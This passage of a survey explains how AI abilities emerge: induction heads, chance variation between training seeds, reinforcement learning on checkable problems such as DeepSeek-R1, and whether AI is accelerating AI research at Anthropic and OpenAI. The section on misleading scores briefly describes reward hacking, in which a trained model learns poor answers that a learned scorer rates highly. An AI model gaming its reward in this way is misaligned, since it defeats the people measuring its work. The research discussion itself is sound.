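2. At the second "Doctor", a head in a later layer searches for a token with that record and finds "Varga". This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "Varga" forward, which makes it more likely as the next word.

The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it is a rule rather than a table of common phrases. It needs two layers, and one-layer models don't develop it.

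"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of the improvement came during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. An architectural change that altered when the heads could form also shifted the timing of the improvement. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational. Induction heads probably contribute to in-context learning there, but it is less certain that they account for most of it.

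*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time a simplified transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a plateau in training during which the model had narrowed its answer from five possible labels to the two in the prompt but was still choosing between them at random. Its loss then fell to almost zero as the induction heads formed.

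### Skills made of several parts

An induction head is of little use without the earlier head that supplies its information. Many skills may depend on several parts in this way, so steady progress on each part can look like sudden progress on the whole. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) tested this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The models learned from synthetic images built from a few concepts, then had to produce combinations missing from the training data. Their success at this depended on the product of their abilities with the individual concepts, so the ability to combine them appeared suddenly.

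The same multiplication makes scores on long answers rise suddenly when every token has to be right. Someone who could test each concept separately could predict success on the combination fairly well. The researchers suggest that the effect may partly explain why some abilities appear suddenly in large models, but they built the concepts into their own data.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies percolation theory, from physics, to transformers trained on a formal language. The theory describes what happens as links form at random between many separate points. At first there are only small clusters, but past a critical density many of them join into one very large cluster. In the simplest version, if each point has c links on average, the share S of points in the largest cluster satisfies S = 1 − e^(−cS). That share is close to zero when c is below 1, but it is 18% at c = 1.1,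 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. If a skill depends on connecting many separately learned facts, a model could therefore learn facts at a steady rate with no visible effect on the skill until it passed the threshold. A researcher who knows how the facts connect can calculate the threshold in advance. This is feasible for a formal language, because someone wrote down its rules, but much harder for English.

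### Runs that differ only by chance

All these experiments vary something on purpose, but training also varies randomly with the seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into two separate groups, one that did well and one that failed. On a second task, counting, performance followed a nearly straight line across model sizes with one seed and jumped suddenly with another, though the data and settings were the same.

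As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Suppose a model either has a skill or lacks it, and the chance of having it is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size, as is usual, will see a single clean jump from failure to success 57% of the time. In another 41% of cases, the skill will appear and then disappear at a larger size.

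Models still needed at least three layers to handle the longer sums. Successes appeared abruptly at that size, although most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably larger. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the model's worst prediction in each answer. The dispute over scoring therefore leaves out a third possibility, that individual models differ sharply while the odds of success change smoothly.

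The evidence from larger models is more limited. Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer, then retrained each model with 80 random seeds on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. When 5% of the data were exam questions, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored roughly at chance or better. The larger model reached that level consistently with only 10%. Much of this difference was in whether a model had relearned the required answer format, which is a minor skill compared with knowing the answers. Training loss across the 80 seeds formed a single smooth group, with no sign of the split.

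*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found a likely source of this randomness in the Pythia models. On a string-repetition task, all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The larger models also tended to learn the task earlier, though the step varied between runs.

The researchers then compared each model just after a skill appeared with a saved copy from just before. They ran both on the same prompt and transferred the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy to the earlier one, leaving everything else in the earlier copy unchanged. These patterns determine which earlier tokens each head draws on. The transfer recovered most of the missing performance at repeating strings, continuing numbered lists and naming the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives something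 to the other. The earlier copy therefore already had most of what it needed to use the right information, but its heads were not yet drawing on the right tokens.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the skill appeared. They got a similar result on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends on three neighbouring symbols in the previous row. With rows of 512 symbols, a four-layer transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right three symbols, it began learning after about 100 steps. Shorter rows also made the task learnable, even though the rule was no simpler. Adding attention heads helped too, perhaps because each head searches separately for a useful pattern. If so, larger models learn skills more reliably partly because they make more attempts at once.

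### Warning signs inside a network

Nanda's measures began to change about 8,000 passes before performance on unseen sums improved. But calculating them required the five frequencies, which the researchers had identified from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers usually derive a measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages. Transferring attention patterns has the same limitation, since it requires a later copy of the model that already has the skill. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no way to predict when the sudden change would come, even for this one small task.

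A measure can be useful before a skill appears if researchers already know the skill's mechanism from other models. For example, they can look for induction heads at any point in training by checking whether a head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In the 2024 study of induction heads, however, this measure rose at about the same time as the loss fell, so it gave little advance notice. It would also miss a skill that relies on an unfamiliar mechanism.

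Some theories have predicted behaviour that researchers had not yet observed. One explains grokking as a competition between memorising and the general rule, in which the rule is more efficient only when there is enough data. This implied that a network that had learned the rule should go back to memorising if its training continued on a much smaller dataset, and experiments then confirmed it, according to the 2026 review. But the prediction concerns how a known skill depends on data, and doesn't help to identify a skill that no model has yet learned.

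Repeated training may be a more practical way to get warning. In the addition experiments, a few runs succeeded at sizes where most failed, so a developer who trained many small models could detect a skill before it became typical. The developer would still need a test for that skill, and the method can't detect anything below the minimum size. Its value for frontier models is uncertain because the attention-transfer experiments stopped at 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's size, and tested only elementary skills.

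## Experiments in learning from feedback

In most of the experiments so far, a network learned from existing data. A network trained with feedback learns from scores on its own attempts, and this training accounts for much of the difference in ability between recent models with nearly equal loss. Some researchers argue that a good enough learner with a score to maximise would become generally intelligent.

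### The argument that reward is enough

The best-known version comes from Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*. All four worked at DeepMind, and Sutton was one of them. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and a reward, a single number that measures progress, can express a very wide range of goals.
2. In a rich environment, even a simple reward takes many abilities to earn. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places and mislead thieves.
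3. Anything that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
4. A powerful enough system that learns by trial and error will in practice learn to earn a high reward.

The third step is nearly true by definition, because if success requires planning, any system that succeeds can plan. The fourth is the one that matters to engineers, and Silver and colleagues call it a conjecture. They offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. In one of their examples, a system gets a point for every round pebble it collects. To maximise its score, it might have to understand tides, build vehicles and found a corporation. But a real learner could become very good at walking along a beach and then stop improving, because none of the small changes it tries gets it more pebbles.

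TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the thesis is too vague to mean much and that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The objection has some merit, because Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that performs well at maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. Any failure can then be blamed on the algorithm rather than the thesis. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, object to representing reward as a single number. The journal version, *Scalar reward is not enough*, discusses vector rewards, which keep several objectives separate. Their objection is mostly about safety, and an unsafe system could still be very capable.

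Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, restated the thesis for an industry built on language models. They concede that earlier reinforcement learning did not get beyond closed problems with one precisely defined reward, while training on human text produced a much wider range of skills. They now claim that human data can't take a system far past what people already know, so systems will have to act over long periods and learn from the results. They want rewards to measure what an action led to, such as exam results for a tutoring program, rather than an expert's opinion beforehand, because an expert who doesn't recognise a better strategy will mark it down.

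Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Because it started with human proofs, it supports a weaker claim than the one made in 2021. They also wrote that progress from human data alone was slowing, which is hard to reconcile with the faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026.

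### Self-play

The main evidence in 2021 was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves. Its reward was 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these together and found opening sequences that were new to human players. In chess, the same method led to different skills, such as keeping the king safe. Although the method worked for all three games, DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so each network could play only one game.

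In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of AI agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and the seekers scored when one could. Neither team earned points for using objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders first learned to run away and then to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to get in with ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place first. The seekers then discovered they could stand on a box and ride it to a shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed. Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box in place before building.

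Feedback was easy in these cases because exact rules settled who had won, a computer could play millions of games, and the opponent improved at the same rate as the learner, which kept the results informative. The result of a game carries one bit of information if either side is equally likely to win. When a beginner beats a grandmaster once in a thousand games, each result carries about 0.011 bits on average, because it is nearly always the same.

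### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

A maths problem has no opponent, but it often has an answer that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to train a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning first. Training went as follows:

1. The model receives a question in maths, coding or logic and writes 16 separate attempts, each with reasoning followed by an answer.
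2. A program gives each attempt a score for accuracy, by comparing the answer with the known one or running the code on test cases. It gives a second score for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The program compares each attempt with the other 15. Its advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The learning rule makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.
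5. The cycle repeats with 32 questions at each step, for 10,400 steps.

If four attempts out of 16 are right, then, leaving aside the score for format, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 93% for a question that the model gets right 15% of the time, but only 1.6% for one it gets right 0.1% of the time.

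On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. Some sources, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give an earlier figure of 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The model's reasoning grew longer throughout training, and at one point it suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Accuracy also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, so the earlier limit had probably been holding the model back.

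This training took about 5.3 million attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of the amount used for pretraining.

### What the base model has to bring

The same training can help one model much more than another. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen got about 60% right and Llama 30%.

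The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen did all of these more often than Llama. To test whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits. Reinforcement learning then brought it up to Qwen's level or above. Examples that showed the habits but had wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help, so length alone was not the cause. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on web pages about maths selected for these habits.

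The result comes from an intervention, not just a correlation, but it covers only one game. The explanation follows from the advantage formula, because the learning rule can strengthen only what appears in successful attempts.

Pretraining also affects how quickly models improve with feedback. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The rate of improvement during reinforcement learning also rose roughly linearly with the amount of pretraining data. So pretraining loss can help forecast the results of feedback when every model receives the same feedback, but commercial models receive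 different feedback.

### Whether feedback creates abilities or only elicits them

If reinforcement learning needs the base model to succeed sometimes, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The following example has two problems.

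| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training has made this model far better at a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in maths, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, as training continued, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

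One objection is that a base model with hundreds of tries can guess a numerical answer. The team checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest solvable problems in a set of school maths questions. For 24 of the 25 problems the base model had answered, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

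Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two replies. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues found that prolonged training let a model solve a wider range of problems. Wen and colleagues found that the comparison can change when researchers mark the reasoning as well as the final answer.

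Cheng's team found that training Qwen3-14B could either lower or raise the share of problems it solved when given 1,024 attempts. After training on maths, the model solved more of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt but fewer in 1,024. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 maths problems reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark.

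They also sorted the models' solutions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, averaging 2.66 against 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts can easily miss a rare strategy, so this doesn't show that these strategies were new. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses strategies it already has can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a given number of attempts.

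Some 2026 experiments show how little it can take to bring out an ability. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing the first two tokens of each response raised the base version of Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. In a separate run, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

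On harder problems, a cue at the start is not enough. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems, on which training had raised Qwen3-4B's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain, so the base model needed the trained model for only a few choices. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model, so the loss of range is a partly avoidable side effect of training.

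The clearest evidence of new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language with rules for replacing strings of letters, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the usual method of applying one rule at a time needed more tokens than that. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused them on new problems.

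Because the researchers controlled the pretraining data, they could also check where the shortcuts came from. Shortcuts developed only if the model had been exposed to several reductions in a row. A model that saw reductions equally often, but scattered, developed hardly any. The researchers then repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits within 16 attempts, though all were too long for the usual method. The starting model rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. But these circuits were out of its reach because of the token limit, and reinforcement learning gave it a faster method based on rules it already had.

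Two other papers also argue that learning from feedback can create new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features in a model that had almost no link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning and a clear link by the end. This is suggestive, but a feature may already exist early on and be inactive because the model has no use for it yet. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on sub-tasks it can already solve lets it construct long solutions that it couldn't construct before.

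Suppose that a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then has about one chance in a thousand of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 12% of the time. One side can call this elicitation, because the base model could already do every step, and the other can call it a new ability, because the base model would almost never have produced a solution. For forecasting, the useful finding is that feedback can teach a model to combine steps reliably, but only if the model can already do each step some of the time. None of these experiments used the leading companies' largest models, so they don't establish how far that process can go.

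### How the returns level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how a model improves as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, the pass rate R on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve in compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. With a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the formula gives these values.

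| GPU-hours | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 40% | 47% | 52% | 56% | 58% |

The first doubling adds seven points and the last adds two. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

Different methods had different ceilings, and some that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also did better. The curve therefore shows where one set-up stops improving, and a developer can respond by changing the set-up.

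It is also uncertain whether the S-shape holds outside the range researchers have measured. Some developers, including Meta for its Muse Spark model, report gains that rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training and show no sign of levelling off. Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs and found that they fit almost equally well. When they trained for nearly twice as long, the run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included coding levelled off. Predictions were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning.

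*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, and noted that there are few earlier studies. Research on how reinforcement learning scales is about five years behind the equivalent work on pretraining. It forecasts scores on problems like those in training, but not yet which new abilities will appear.

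### Scores that mislead, and tasks without a score

DeepSeek used fixed rules to score R1-Zero because it had found that learned scorers become unreliable in large-scale training. A learned scorer is a second network trained to predict which answers people or other models would prefer. The model being trained eventually learns to give poor answers that the scorer rates highly, which researchers call reward hacking.

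DeepSeek had no rule for scoring answers to writing tasks and general questions. R1-Zero was weak at these, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the final R1 model, the company trained one model to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers, and another to score safety, using 106,000 labelled examples. It used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

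Checking only the final answer can also be too weak a test, because it accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave their model a point for ending on the right letter, whether or not its steps obeyed the rules. When they trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts, it copied the invalid steps in them, and its progress soon stalled. With reinforcement learning, invalid steps stayed rare because the model also learned from failed attempts, where such steps were more common.

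The evidence is mixed on Amodei's question of whether skills carry over from checkable tasks to others. In Cheng's experiments, the same maths training moved a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths. Epoch AI found faster progress with reasoning models but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check, because the measures that showed it rely heavily on maths and programming. Silver and Sutton's proposal to reward real consequences would extend feedback to many more tasks. But that feedback can be much slower than in chess, where a computer can finish a game in seconds. A health adviser might have to wait months for a result that also depends on many other things.

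### Training on a model's own output

R1-Zero improved by learning from text it had written, but the same practice can ruin a model if the text is not scored. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of language models, each trained on the output of the one before. Quality fell with each generation, and rare content disappeared first. This happens partly because each model learns from only a sample of the previous model's output. If one text in 1,000 mentions some fact, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and the next model then cannot learn it.

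Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this set-up throws away the original data at every generation, which no sensible developer would do. When they kept the human data and added each model's output to it, the collapse did not occur. They proved for a simple linear model that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original error if the data accumulate. Keeping the old data removes the strongest version of the worry, but it only prevents the models from getting much worse. To get better, they need information from outside, which in R1-Zero's case came from the answer checker.

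### Conditions the experiments support

1. The starting system must sometimes succeed. This has the best support, since Gandhi's and Abdulsalam's teams both changed what the model had learned beforehand and found that the results of feedback changed.
2. The score must stay accurate while the system is learning to exploit it. Game rules and answer checks mostly pass this test, and learned scorers pass it only for a while.
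3. Attempts must be cheap, because even the successful cases needed millions of them.
4. The tasks must stay neither too easy nor too hard. Self-play ensures this automatically. With a fixed set of problems, developers have to find harder ones as the model improves, though nobody in these experiments tested how much of the levelling-off this would prevent.
5. The training tasks must cover the skills that developers want, because gains in maths don't reliably carry over to other subjects.
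6. Something outside the model, such as human data or an independent check, must keep correcting it.

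## AI systems doing AI research

Training feedback improves one model at a time. AI systems can also help build their successors by writing code, running experiments and proposing new methods. If this research feedback is strong enough, developers could reach general intelligence much sooner than by adding compute and data alone.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a still better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

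Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the conclusion needs another premise. If improvements get harder to find as machines get better, each machine may take longer to design than the last, even though its designer is cleverer.

### When research feedback accelerates

Let S be the level of AI software, so that when S doubles, training a model to a given standard takes half as much compute. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving the software. A standard economic model of innovation is then

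growth rate of S = c × R^m × S^−b

The growth rate is a proportional rate, such as 30% a year, and c is a constant. The exponent m measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves and the easy ideas run out.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI systems do all of it, R rises with S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting S in place of R gives

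growth rate of S = c × S^(m−b)

Growth therefore speeds up only if m is larger than b (m/b > 1). Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(m−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−m) times as long. This factor is 0.87 if m = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and 1.15 if the two values are swapped. The results below assume that the first doubling takes a year.

| m and b | m/b | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
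|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.67 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 20.2 years |

With a ratio of 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. That is impossible, so the formula must break down at some point, and it is useful only for telling whether progress initially speeds up. With a ratio of 0.67, AI systems do all the research and the software still improves a thousandfold, but more and more slowly, so fully automating AI research is not enough for an explosion.

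### Estimates of the ratio

The easiest way to estimate m/b is to look at a period of steady progress. If software improves at a constant rate while companies keep adding people and chips, the added effort must be just offsetting the added difficulty. The ratio then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year and that staff and chips roughly triple too, which gives a ratio of about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, on the borderline.

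The other estimates of software progress that they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining methods in small models, to tenfold, for all methods combined. If effort still triples each year, the ratio could be from 0.37 to 2.1. The figures for effort are also weak, because published staff numbers include people who do no research and companies don't reveal how much they spend on running AI systems for research. That spending may be rising very fast, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

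AI systems don't yet do all the research, so the current strength of the loop also depends on how much they help. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by two other numbers: the increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the number of points gained when software improves by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5. If the ratio is 1, the product exceeds 1 only if each point adds at least 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

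The figure is probably lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That implies about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16) and a product of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point.

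But the conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. With the fourfold gain and a ratio of 2.1, the product rises to about 1.2, enough for the loop to sustain itself. The benefit per point is also probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists say that the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of software progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

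### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic let an outside group, METR, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

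METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of analysis method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

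Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a different explanation, in which capability jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If so, the most important data points come from models that nobody outside the company can test.

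*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed more in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. R&D compute includes the compute used to train models and to run experiments that test new ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, increasing labour alone tenfold speeds up progress 3.5-fold, while increasing both labour and compute tenfold speeds it up tenfold.

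The two estimates partly reflect different ways of assigning credit, because AI may be the reason the extra compute was worth buying. Tadepalli's way is more useful for predicting what happens next. Better software can't produce more chips by itself, so any acceleration that came from buying chips would stop if the purchases stopped.

Redactions are the biggest obstacle to judging METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything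 might not settle the matter. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic has been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that the true figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

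### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each normally supplies half and only software speeds up, software progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
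2. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

A tenfold increase is more like each researcher doing ten days' work in a day than each having ten assistants. Anthropic employees informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. An influential 2025 study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

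### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI has published more about its agents' work than about its overall pace. In September, it said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

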